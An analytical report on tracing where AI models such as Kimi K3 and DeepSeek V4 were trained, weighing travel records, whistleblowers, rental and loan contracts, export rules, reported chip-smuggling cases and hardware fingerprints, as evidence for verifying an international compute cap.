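None of the public traces identifies a building. The flights point only to a country, and the registry document points to Kuala Lumpur, but a company can register an office there and rent servers anywhere in Malaysia. Power use would not have helped much either. A cluster of 300 eight-chip servers draws about 4 MW before cooling, even if the servers are the newer B200 type. The real-estate firm Jones Lang LaSalle estimated nearly 2,000 MW of data-center capacity for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, so the cluster would account for roughly 0.2% of it.

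These traces are also much easier to see in hindsight. Huang and Lin had sources who took part in the planning, and someone who already knows the story can recognize the right company registration. Without such sources, an investigator would have had to pick the company out from all the other new ones with local directors and a foreign parent. Huang and Lin named neither the developer nor the data center. A week later, the Malaysian government said it was verifying the report, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). A government is better placed than a newspaper to check such a report because it can compare flight, customs and company records.

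### Engineers, couriers and technicians

The engineers' travel was informative in this case because they were acting as couriers. Engineers normally don't have to travel to the data center, because they can start a training run, watch it and restart it after a crash from a laptop in another country. Their movements therefore mostly show where their office is. A team that spends three months in Beijing may be training a model in Beijing, Johor or Abu Dhabi.

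Huang and Lin's sources said the company flew the drives because sending the data over the internet could take months. Eighty terabytes would take about 74 days at 100 megabits per second, but only about a week at 1 gigabit per second, a speed many offices can buy. *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*, in Tom's Hardware, puts 80 terabytes on each drive, or 4.8 petabytes in total. That would take more than a year to send at 1 gigabit per second, so flying would have been the only sensible choice. But no hard drive on sale at the time held 80 terabytes, and the Journal's wording fits a total of 80 terabytes, or a little over one per drive. The next developer with a data set like this may well send it over a faster line. The results are even easier to move, since 500 gigabytes would take about 11 hours at 100 megabits per second.

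Installers have to be at the site to put in the racks and connect the cables and cooling, and technicians have to be there to replace the chips and power supplies that fail during a long run. If a server maker sends its installers to an unremarkable industrial park for several weeks, the park probably has many new servers, which would be a good reason to add the site to the list or move it up. But technicians usually work for the data center or the equipment maker and may serve dozens of customers, so their presence shows that a site has hardware but doesn't show whose model ran on it.

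A courier can link the model to the data center, as the engineers with the suitcases did. But a developer that expects surveillance can give the drives to a freight company, or to an employee who isn't named on any research paper.

Dates help to separate relevant trips from ordinary ones, just as they help to rule out sites. Couriers have to bring the data before the training run starts, and installers have to come even earlier. Many irrelevant trips will still remain, because engineers also travel for conferences, holidays and job interviews, and people tend to have many other reasons to visit cities with a lot of data centers.

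### Silence, interviews and whistleblowers

Researchers can also reveal a secret project when they stop publishing. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through American and British journals for reactions to his work on uranium fission. He found none, and he noticed that the leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin about it.

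He was right about the project, but he could not tell from missing articles where the work was going on. The US Army chose the site of Los Alamos, the laboratory where physicists designed the bomb, only late that year. The Soviets later learned about the work there from people at the laboratory, including Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall.

Flyorov's method would be weaker against an AI developer. It worked because nuclear physicists had been publishing freely and then stopped. AI labs already withhold much of their research, so another missing paper is little evidence of a secret project. It might be stronger evidence if a whole team that used to publish every few months stopped at once. But investigators who start with an over-cap model already know that the project existed, and they could learn nothing more from a halt in publishing.

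Proposals for verifying AI agreements put more weight on asking insiders. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective. They cite strong precedent and the wide range of claims insiders can help verify, from development practices to chip production. Scher and colleagues would use both to enforce their draft's restrictions on AI research. They also list whistleblowers as a way to find chips, along with supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, power monitoring and challenge inspections.

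How much an insider can help locate the data center depends on their job. An engineer who trained the model remotely can confirm the dates and the number of chips but may know the cluster only by its name. A technician knows the building but may never have heard of the model. Whoever arranged the rental is most likely to know about both the model and the building, but few people in a company do that job. Inspectors who can't reach that person could still combine two partial accounts. If an engineer remembers that the run stopped for nine hours on a certain night, and a technician at one site remembers a nine-hour power failure on the same night, the two accounts together are strong evidence that the model was trained at that site.

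The MIRI draft would ban concentrations of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. A technician who knew of an undeclared hall with 300 servers could therefore report a violation without knowing what the servers were for.

Scher and Thiergart assume that the most serious violators would be states with ample resources. A state can coach its engineers before an interview and punish anybody who talks, so denials from ten engineers are not good evidence that a site doesn't exist. A detailed admission is better evidence because inspectors can check it against electricity bills, job logs or the building itself.

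### The privacy objection

An agreement could go further and list key personnel, requiring that their travel and job changes be reported. That would put thousands of people under surveillance because of their profession, though nearly all of them would have done nothing wrong. Governments could also use the list to stop engineers from emigrating or to pressure their families. Suspicion would fall unevenly, since a Chinese engineer carrying a suitcase in Kuala Lumpur would attract more attention than an American doing the same. If investigators had the wrong developer, as they would have in the week of Hunter Alpha, they would be searching the private lives of the wrong company's staff.

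Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would create some openings for authoritarian abuse and that verification could leak sensitive information. But they expect less authoritarian risk under the agreement than on the present course, and they argue that a race to superintelligence would be worse than any of these problems. This argument supports the agreement as a whole, so someone could accept it and still think that a permanent register of engineers' movements is a bad idea.

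A better reply is to limit the search. Investigators could wait until they have a named developer and evidence of an over-cap model, and then ask only for existing records from the months around the training run. They would lose little by giving up the permanent register, because most engineers' travel is weak evidence of where a model was trained. In the Malaysian case, a limited search would have needed one company's staff list, several months of flight and customs records, and the company registers in Singapore and Kuala Lumpur.

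## Kimi K3: an accusation, a contract and three possible regions

Moonshot AI put its name on Kimi K3, so investigators already knew who made it and could start with contracts and payments. Between July and November 2026, an American official, a bank loan and several news reports linked Moonshot to AI chips in Thailand, western China and Europe. These sources contain a lot of information about Moonshot's search for chips but little evidence of where it trained K3.

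### "GB300s in Thailand"

K3 came out in mid-July. On July 22 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". The GB300 is one of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kratsios called this a breach of export rules. Neither Nvidia nor Moonshot responded to requests for comment.

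Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, to build K3. He presented no evidence that K3 incorporated Fable's outputs, as Chow (2026) notes in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Officials didn't publish technical evidence for the claim about the chips either.

Kratsios alleged that Moonshot acquired some servers, in a place he did not specify, and used others in Thailand. The headline of Ferreira (2026), *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, adds that Moonshot got around Chinese import controls as well as American export controls, which suggests that some of the hardware entered China. So even if the accusation is entirely true, Moonshot could have trained K3 in Thailand, in China or somewhere else. Kratsios named no facility, operator or city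 in Thailand, and no public report appears to have named one since.

He also wrote "likely" and "AI models", and did not say in that sentence that the Thai chips had trained K3. Some of the coverage was more specific. *Kimi K3 under fire* (Li, 2026) describes a US investigation into allegations that Moonshot trained K3 with GB300s outside China. These articles all seem to go back to the US government, so an investigator who collected them might wrongly count them as independent evidence that K3 was trained abroad.

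The hardware fingerprint in K3's weights gives the accusation some independent support. In November, Unemployment Labs matched K3 to a GB200 or GB300. Those chips were not an obvious guess in July, when at least one Chinese analysis assumed Hoppers. If American officials were right about the chips, they probably had a real source, and that source may also have been right about the country. But a source who saw an invoice for GB300 servers could know the chip type and have only a rumor about where Moonshot used them.

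### Thirty-two servers in Qingyang

On November 10, Bloomberg reported on financing documents that placed Moonshot's chips inside China. Stan (2026) summarizes them in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*. According to the documents, Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, a western Chinese city and national computing hub. The price was 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), or about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg put at roughly 350% more than the going rate in the United States.

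The servers belonged to Lingmeixin, a Beijing company whose website describes it as a distributor of DJI drones. It bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks and had recently moved into AI. To pay for them, Lingmeixin borrowed 200 million yuan from Beijing Zhongguancun Bank and pledged both the servers and the Moonshot contract as security. The documents do not show how the drinks company got the servers, and Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained an export license.

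Moonshot disputes the documents. It says it has no business relationship with the owner of the servers and did not take part in the financing or approve it. Nvidia said the firms involved are not its customers and don't receive its support. Super Micro, the American company that made the servers, said it doesn't do business with those firms and follows all US export rules.

The two American companies could be telling the truth even if the servers are in Qingyang, because the drinks company could have bought them from a reseller. Moonshot's denial is harder to reconcile with the documents. Lingmeixin may have invented or exaggerated the contract, because a bank is more willing to lend to a company with a famous tenant. But the bank had 200 million yuan at stake, so it had good reason to check. Alternatively, Moonshot may have rented the servers through an intermediary and had no direct relationship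 with Lingmeixin.

After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. A company would remove the name whether it was correcting a false record or hiding a true one, so the removal doesn't show whether the original records were accurate. Because records can change like this, investigators should copy them before asking anyone about them.

### Why Qingyang is a poor match for K3

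Suppose that the Qingyang documents are accurate. They still describe the wrong servers for K3, for reasons of timing, size and chip type.

Moonshot signed the contract in August, the month after it released K3. Companies sometimes start using equipment before they sign the contract for it, but K3's training must have begun by about May, so Moonshot would have had to start using this equipment at least three months before signing.

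Servers of this type hold eight chips each, so 32 servers make 256 chips. Unemployment Labs estimates that K3 needed 2,000 to 3,000 chips for two to three months, or about 6,000 chip-months. At the same speed per chip, 256 chips would have taken nearly two years, but Nvidia announced the B300 only in March 2025, 16 months before K3's release. This suggests that the 32 servers did not train K3 on their own, though the argument is weaker at the low end of the estimate. If 1,000 chips were enough, 256 could have done the work in eight months to a year. The 32 servers could also have been part of a larger cluster that Moonshot rented under several contracts.

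The B300 also has 148 streaming multiprocessors, while K3's weights match a chip with 152. If Moonshot trained K3 in Qingyang, it must have created the starting weights on a different type of chip.

Each of these problems has a possible explanation, but Qingyang could be K3's origin only if all the explanations were true. Moonshot would have had to use the servers months before signing for them, combine them with others or run them for most of a year, and import its starting weights from another machine. That is unlikely, so Qingyang ranks last.

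The B300s seem less surprising because a small part of Kimi K2.7-Code, the earlier Moonshot model, matches a B200 or B300. Moonshot therefore seems to have used at least one of these chips at an unidentified location before the Qingyang contract existed.

None of this confirms Thailand, because ruling out one site makes all the others more likely, including those nobody has thought of. For example, an investigator might start with a 40% chance for Thailand, 10% for Qingyang and 50% for everywhere else. If Qingyang falls to zero, Thailand rises only to 44%, and everywhere else rises to 56%. Other sites in China also remain possible, since the mismatch applies to these 32 servers, not the whole country.

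The Qingyang site didn't train K3, but it could still have broken a strict compute cap by training a smaller model. At the speed of a B200 and 35% utilization, 256 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, in about 57 days.

### Europe, Indonesia and the next model

Moonshot was also looking for chips in Europe. CNBC reported that it was in talks with at least one European data center to lease clusters of 8,000 or more chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* of November 5. Moonshot mainly wanted them for inference, which means running finished models for users, but was also interested in training capacity. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, describes the possible suppliers as neoclouds, cloud companies that specialize in renting AI chips to customers.

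Two weeks later Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The deal was worth nearly six times the estimated cost of renting 3,000 chips for 90 days, so Moonshot was presumably planning much more than one run of K3's size.

These talks and deals are probably for future computing needs. Chen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that by late July Moonshot was already planning Kimi K4, a significantly larger model, and seeking more Blackwells for it. It also had to run K3 for its customers. A company growing this quickly will sign many contracts after a model's release, and investigators who search for its name will find the recent ones first.

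| Lead | Chips | Timing | Fit with K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | GB300s, number unknown | before July 22 | right type, but no facility or dates |
| Servers Moonshot acquired, place unknown | GB300s, number unknown | before July 22 | right type, but not even a country |
| Qingyang | 256 B300s | contract from August | wrong type, too few, too late |
| Europe | clusters of 8,000 or more | talks in November | too late |
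| Indonesia | Blackwells, number unknown | deal dropped in November | no sign of use before July |

The most detailed leads fit K3 worst. The Qingyang lead includes a city, an owner, a price and a server count, but Qingyang is almost certainly the wrong place. Thailand fits better, partly because there is so little information that could contradict it.

### What a rental contract can show

The Qingyang contract would have been excellent evidence if it had been dated earlier and had listed 300 servers with GB300s. A contract for AI chips normally names the customer, the hardware, the site and the dates. Investigators can compare the customer with the model's developer, the hardware with the fingerprint and the dates with the model's release, and then visit the site. No other type of document provides as much of the information needed to link a model to a building.

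The main gap in the evidence is that nothing links the rented chips to a particular model. A customer who rents 2,000 chips for a year does not have to tell the owner what it will train on them, or whether it will train anything. To show that a particular model was trained there, investigators would still need job records or a witness.

Customers can also stay out of the contract by using a subsidiary, as the Chinese developer in the Malaysian case did. A cloud company may also act as a reseller, leasing a hall from a data-center owner and renting the chips to a developer under a separate contract. The lease names the building but not the developer, while the rental contract names the developer but may promise only "capacity" in some region. Investigators need both contracts, and the cloud company may be the only party that has both.

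Loans complicate the ownership of the chips. In Qingyang, the bank had a claim on the servers, Lingmeixin owned them, somebody ran the data center that housed them, and Moonshot may have used them. Searching ownership records for Moonshot's name would have found nothing. But the contract became known because of the loan. A lender wants to know what it can seize if the borrower stops paying, so its files may contain serial numbers, an address and a copy of the rental agreement. For investigators with legal powers, the bank could be a better place to start than the developer, especially since it has no obvious interest in hiding where its collateral is.

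Payments are useful evidence even without the contract. A transfer of tens of millions of dollars from an AI lab to a drone distributor would look odd. An unusually high price is also a clue, because it suggests that the customer couldn't buy the same capacity openly.

The price also allows a crude estimate of the missing dates. The Qingyang rental cost about $253,000 per chip. If that is 350% above the American rate, the same rental in the United States would cost about $56,000 per chip, which pays for around 19 months at an assumed $4 an hour. A contract of that length starting in August 2026 would run into 2028, which would fit a company that was preparing for its next model.

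Even a truthful contract may not be precise enough for an inspection. The published details of the Qingyang deal give only the city, which is a national computing hub and probably has many data centers. Inspectors would need the street address and preferably the hall within the building.

### Rules that make providers identify their customers

Investigators can't count on finding a leaked loan file. Customer-identification rules would require cloud providers to identify and record who rents their chips, much as banks do for account holders. The hard part is finding out who controls the customer. In Kuala Lumpur, a provider that checked only the company register would have found three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. To learn about the Chinese developer, it would have had to ask who controlled that parent.

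Since November 17, 2023, US rules have required exporters to get a license before sending advanced AI chips to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the companies are in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, restated this requirement in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. An exporter would therefore have needed a license to send GB300s to a Moonshot subsidiary in Bangkok.

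By contrast, Hess wrote as late as November 6 that US law did not restrict cloud providers from renting computing time to Chinese companies. In Kratsios's accusation, "acquired" may therefore describe an illegal act and "accessed" a legal one. Under a compute cap, this difference would not matter, because the operations count toward the limit no matter who owns the chips.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed going further, by requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained certain large AI models. Of the American proposals, this one came closest to linking a customer to a training run, but it would not have applied to an independent Thai provider. The reporting requirement was based on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

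That same month, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have set up worldwide licensing for AI chips, with different conditions for different groups of countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and formally removed most of it in November 2026.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

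The rule that removed the framework also closed much of the gap for renting. BIS says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to prevent companies from avoiding chip restrictions through data centers in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The test covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

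The data center itself can be anywhere, although the summary of one news article, Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the rule as covering data centers in the embargoed countries.

Separately, exporters now need licenses to send these chips to Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore or Brazil. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent can qualify for an exclusion, but the exporter has to report those sales. BIS cites the risk that chips sent to these countries will end up elsewhere. The same government made the accusation about K3 and wrote this list, so Thailand's inclusion is not further evidence about K3.

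"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a rating that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. A B200 performs 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its rating is 2,250 × 16 = 36,000, and the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips.

A provider could rent out more chips before reaching the threshold if they were older. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) puts Nvidia's H200 below 21,000 TPP, so the provider could rent out at least 571 of them. K3's cluster would have been about three times the limit even at the low estimate of 1,000 Blackwells.

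The threshold is too high for a compute cap. At 35% utilization, 333 B200s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 44 days, so a developer could break the cap in the MIRI draft on a cluster that needs no license under this part of the rule. Providers can't avoid the threshold simply by dividing the chips among buildings, because BIS adds up the chips in data centers that are networked to work as a unified whole. But a developer could rent 300 chips from each of several unconnected providers and train a separate over-cap model on each cluster.

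The rule also depends on what the exporter knows. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable and deliberately avoiding the facts, so a seller can't avoid the rule by refusing to ask. Still, a seller who deals with a Thai cloud company may have no good way to check whether one of the company's tenants belongs to somebody in Beijing. The rule partly addresses this by covering later changes of use. If a data center first serves local customers and later rents its chips to a Chinese company, a new transfer of those chips can require a license even if the original sale did not.

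The license files may be the rule's most useful product for locating where a model was trained. An applicant has to identify the parties to the transaction and the intended use, which would give BIS the links missing in the Thai case: a named data center, a quantity of chips and a customer with a Chinese parent. BIS would still have to share the files before international inspectors could use them. The files would also leave out most of what a compute cap needs to cover, including models trained on Chinese-made chips and developers from countries without a US arms embargo.

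The rule could produce some evidence about K3. Operators whose data centers provided significant computing power to Chinese companies before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Those that apply will in effect tell the US government where Chinese companies have been renting restricted chips. Morrison Foerster warns that the rule also contains contestable claims about the legality of earlier rentals, so operators may hesitate to describe what they did in 2026. They can drop the customer instead of applying. Moonshot gave up its Indonesian deal in the week of the announcement, and if K3 was trained at a data center in Thailand, the operator could end that relationship just as quietly.

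## DeepSeek V4: a region named without published evidence

On February 23, 2026, two months before DeepSeek V4 came out, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In Arab News's version of the story, the official added that the chips were "likely clustered at its data center in Inner Mongolia", an autonomous region in northern China that is larger than France and Germany together.

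The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and neither DeepSeek nor the US Commerce Department responded. The Chinese embassy in Washington neither confirmed nor denied anything about the chips, saying that Beijing opposes "drawing ideological lines" and "overstretching the concept of national security".

The official seems to have been surer of the chip type than of the place, since "likely" applies only to the place. An earlier version of the story, in Deccan Herald, says the chips are "likely part of a cluster" at the data center, so the cluster could have included other hardware. Both versions say the Blackwells "helped train" the model, so other chips in other places may also have been used. A Reuters follow-up, published in The Standard as *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers*, mentions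 only a cluster in mainland China and doesn't name a region.

### Servers that moved after an inspection

In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* had already described how the chips could have reached China. It cited six people who said that DeepSeek was using several thousand smuggled Blackwells. They said the smugglers sent the chips to data centers in countries that are allowed to buy them, then dismantled the servers and shipped the parts into China.

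Digitimes (2025) reports that shell companies in Southeast Asia bought the servers, assembled complete data centers and passed on-site audits by Nvidia's partners. Dealers then took the servers apart, got them through customs under false pretenses and reassembled them at Chinese facilities, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) does not name the transit countries.

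DeepSeek did not respond to this report either. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* quotes Nvidia as saying that it had seen no substantiation of "phantom datacenters" and that such smuggling "seems far-fetched", though it would pursue any tip. Nvidia's statement is weak evidence against the story, because the scheme would have worked only if it fooled Nvidia and its partners. Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned Nvidia's earlier denials in a June letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and listed several federal prosecutions that allege such diversion.

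One of those prosecutions makes the story more plausible, although it doesn't involve DeepSeek and the charges are unproven. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and shipped to China. To satisfy the manufacturer's auditors, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers. Before a US government inspection, security cameras filmed one defendant and a broker allegedly using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies.

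Such a scheme can mislead an investigator because the paperwork for the first site can be entirely genuine. The customs form, delivery receipt and signed installation report would all lead to a hall in Southeast Asia that did house the chips for a while, though they may have trained nothing there. The investigator needs to know where the chips were during the training run, and the address only shows where they were on the day of the inspection.

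Electricity records would be a better check than a second visit. A cluster in training draws megawatts day and night for weeks, while an empty hall or a warehouse full of dummy servers draws almost nothing. If the hall's bills are low for the months of the training run, investigators can rule it out and trace where the servers went next. The hall's address would still help, because it leads to the shell company, its directors and the freight firm that collected the servers.

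### The campus at Ulanqab

The data center DeepSeek is planning at Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 350 km from Beijing, is not where V4 was trained, although it is the one that a search for DeepSeek's data center in the region now turns up. In mid-April 2026, DeepSeek was still advertising jobs managing a data center there from the start of construction through to operation, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026). At the end of July, Bloomberg reported that the campus would have one gigawatt of capacity. DeepSeek hopes to have part of it running by the end of 2027 or early 2028, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* (2026).

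DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). The company wants the chips for inference and has no current plan to train models on them. DeepSeek has not confirmed the project, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

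DeepSeek released V4 on April 24, 2026, nine days after the report about the job advertisements. The advertised jobs were for overseeing construction of the campus, so V4 cannot have been trained there.

The two sites are easy to confuse because articles about the campus also repeat the Blackwell allegation. Some retellings of the Bloomberg story also give the wrong location for the campus. The headline of InfoMoney's *DeepSeek, startup chinesa de IA, monta datacenter bilionário de 1 GW* (2026) puts it in Mongolia instead of Inner Mongolia, a region of China. ServerNews puts it northeast of Beijing, but Ulanqab is northwest of the city.

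It is unclear which data center the official meant. DeepSeek may already have been renting space in the region. ServerNews reports that DeepSeek intends to rent capacity from other companies while it builds its own campus, so "its data center" could be a hall in another company's building. Or American officials may have picked up early signs of the Ulanqab project and combined them with separate information about smuggled chips, in which case they would be right about the chips but wrong about their location. No public evidence favors either explanation.

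If DeepSeek was a tenant, several campuses in Inner Mongolia are candidates. Envision, a Chinese energy company, opened one in Ulanqab in August with a planned capacity of 2 GW, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another in the same city, with 221 MW of power for its computers. Epoch AI also lists a Huawei campus at Horinger.

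| Site in Inner Mongolia | What is known | Could it have trained V4? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's planned campus, Ulanqab | Huawei chips planned; partly running in late 2027 or early 2028 | no |
| Envision Galaxy, Ulanqab | opened August 6, 2026 | only if part of it ran months before the opening |
| VNET Bayin, Ulanqab | operating, probably with Huawei chips, possibly for ByteDance | only if it also holds Blackwells |
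| Huawei's campus, Horinger | Huawei chips | only if it also holds Blackwells |
| The data center in the official's claim | Blackwells, according to the official; no published address | yes, if the claim is right |

A small Blackwell cluster would be hard to rule out at a campus like VNET's. Unemployment Labs' best estimate for V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, is 2,000 to 2,500 chips, which would draw 4 to 5 MW, or about 2% of the campus's power for computing. The table also leaves out smaller data centers, and a cluster of this size would fit in many of them.

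The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing the model on Blackwells by early December 2025, and the official spoke of its training in the past tense in late February. Most of the training therefore probably took place that winter or the autumn before, so inspectors would want electricity bills for those months.

### What the fingerprints could test

In November 2026, Unemployment Labs found fingerprints in the weights of both V4 models showing that Blackwell chips created the weights' starting values. This strongly supports the official's claim about the chips.

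Public accounts disagreed about which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. On the day of the model's release, Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had trained V4 on Huawei's Ascend processors. A Reuters report in Emirates 24/7, *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips* (2026), described V4 only as adapted to Huawei's chips. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* concluded that DeepSeek had still trained it on Nvidia hardware.

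The confusion may come from V4's technical report. According to eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break* (2026), DeepSeek wrote in the report that it had verified a scheme for dividing the model's work among many chips on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. Testing a scheme on a chip takes much less work than training a model on it. Some of the later training could still have run on Huawei chips, since the fingerprint covers only the start. But inspectors who relied on Fortune's account would have gone first to places like Horinger, which on present evidence are among the less likely sites.

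The official was right about the chips, but that is only weak evidence for the claim about Inner Mongolia. The Information had published the Blackwell claim about eleven weeks earlier, so an official whose only source was that article would also have named the right chip. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that the official had a separate, well-placed source or relied on the article. If the well-placed source would be right about the chip 95% of the time and the article 80% of the time, the fingerprint raises the chance of a well-placed source from 50% to only 54%. The match for Kimi K3 is stronger evidence, because fewer people expected a GB300.

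The official's other statements were less accurate. Reuters reported that the model could come out as soon as the following week, but it came out two months later. The US also expected DeepSeek to remove the technical signs of American chips, but it left at least some of them. Although DeepSeek may have changed its plans, neither prediction suggests a source close to the company's decisions.

The two V4 models match different types of Blackwell (V4-Flash the B200 or B300, V4-Pro the GB200 or GB300), so they may not have been trained in a single data center. Two clusters or one mixed site would explain the difference. DeepSeek could also have created the starting values away from the training site, but that seems less likely here because it would probably have used the same machine for both models, giving them the same fingerprint.

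A mixed site is plausible if DeepSeek bought from smugglers, since a black-market buyer may have to take whatever is available. But Tom's Hardware reports that, according to The Information's sources, smugglers prefer eight-chip B200 servers to GB200 racks because the servers are smaller and easier to move. That preference fits V4-Flash well but V4-Pro less well, because a full GB200 rack weighs more than a tonne. Smugglers could have taken a rack apart, or DeepSeek could have trained V4-Pro on rented chips abroad, in which case the official was right about one V4 model and wrong about the other.

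The best estimates for the two models add up to between 3,000 and 4,000 chips, which is consistent with the "several thousand" in The Information's report. But "several thousand" would fit most of the estimated range, and the match doesn't help establish the location.

### What an undisclosed source is worth

Secret intelligence could in principle be the best evidence of where a model was trained. An intercepted message might contain a street address, and an informant might have worked in the data center. But outsiders don't know whether the Inner Mongolia claim is based on intelligence like this, so they can't tell which part of the claim it supports. Someone in a smuggling network may know where the chips went without knowing what DeepSeek ran on them. An analyst who inferred the region from DeepSeek's plans to build there wouldn't know where the chips went or what ran on them.

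An article that cites both The Information and Reuters also doesn't necessarily rest on seven independent sources. The Information had six sources and Reuters had one, an official who may have read the same intelligence as some of the six, or may have read The Information's report.

The official may also have had a policy motive for speaking. In February, Washington was debating whether to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200, an older chip. Saif Khan, a former National Security Council official, told Reuters that Chinese AI companies' reliance on smuggled Blackwells showed why H200 approvals would be "a lifeline" for them. Huang and David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, argued that such sales would discourage Huawei and other Chinese competitors from catching up. The claim may still be true, but officials in a policy dispute choose which intelligence to release, and the public doesn't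 see the rest. A government accused of breaking a compute cap would surely raise this objection.

Governments have good reasons to protect their sources, since an informant could go to prison and a company that learns of an intercept will change how it communicates. But under a compute cap, a government could keep the source secret and still give the address to inspectors, who could visit the building and ask for its electricity bills and job logs instead of trusting the source. American intelligence helped nuclear inspectors in North Korea in roughly this way. An exact address can therefore be a very good clue even if its source is unknown, but inspectors can check almost nothing if they have only a region.

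The public version of the Inner Mongolia claim names only a region, and its source is unknown. The MIRI draft allows challenge inspections only of particular places, so a government that wanted one would have to provide more information than it has published. It would also have to do so quickly, because if smugglers could dismantle a data center in Southeast Asia after inspectors left, DeepSeek could do the same in Inner Mongolia after reading about the site in the news.

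## Chip shipments to Southeast Asia: how far the paper trail reaches

If a cluster is moved before inspectors arrive, there are still records of its chips. An AI chip passes through several companies between the factory and a rack, and most of them record something about it. Investigators can check one company's records against another's, which they can't do with a claim from an anonymous official.

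### What each company records

Companies such as Dell, Supermicro and Hewlett Packard Enterprise build Nvidia's chips into servers and sell them to data-center operators, either directly or through intermediaries (Fortune, 2025). In July 2025, the Malaysian company NationGate was the only one in Southeast Asia that built AI servers from Nvidia's chips (Fortune, 2025). Chips can therefore enter Malaysia as loose parts and leave in finished servers, and anyone comparing import and export entries has to allow for that.

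| Step | Typical record | What investigators learn | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | serial number, name of the server maker | a fixed identity for the chip | everything after the sale |
| Server maker | invoice, serial numbers, buyer's statement of who will use the server | the buyer and the claimed user | proof that the statement is true |
| Customs | importer, exporter, date, value, description | the country and usually the importing company | the building, and often the type of chip |
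| Installation | delivery receipt, technicians' sign-off | a street address, perhaps a hall | any later move |
| Warranty | serial number of the failed part, address and contact for the replacement | where the server was on a later date | servers whose owners never ask for help |

Warranty records deserve more attention because the other records mostly end when the server starts work. Parts fail regularly in a cluster of thousands of chips, so an honest operator will keep asking the server maker for replacements. If a site supposedly runs 3,000 chips and nobody there has reported a fault for six months, someone may have moved the servers. But the operator could also be using its own spare parts, and a smuggler's customer will avoid contacting the maker.

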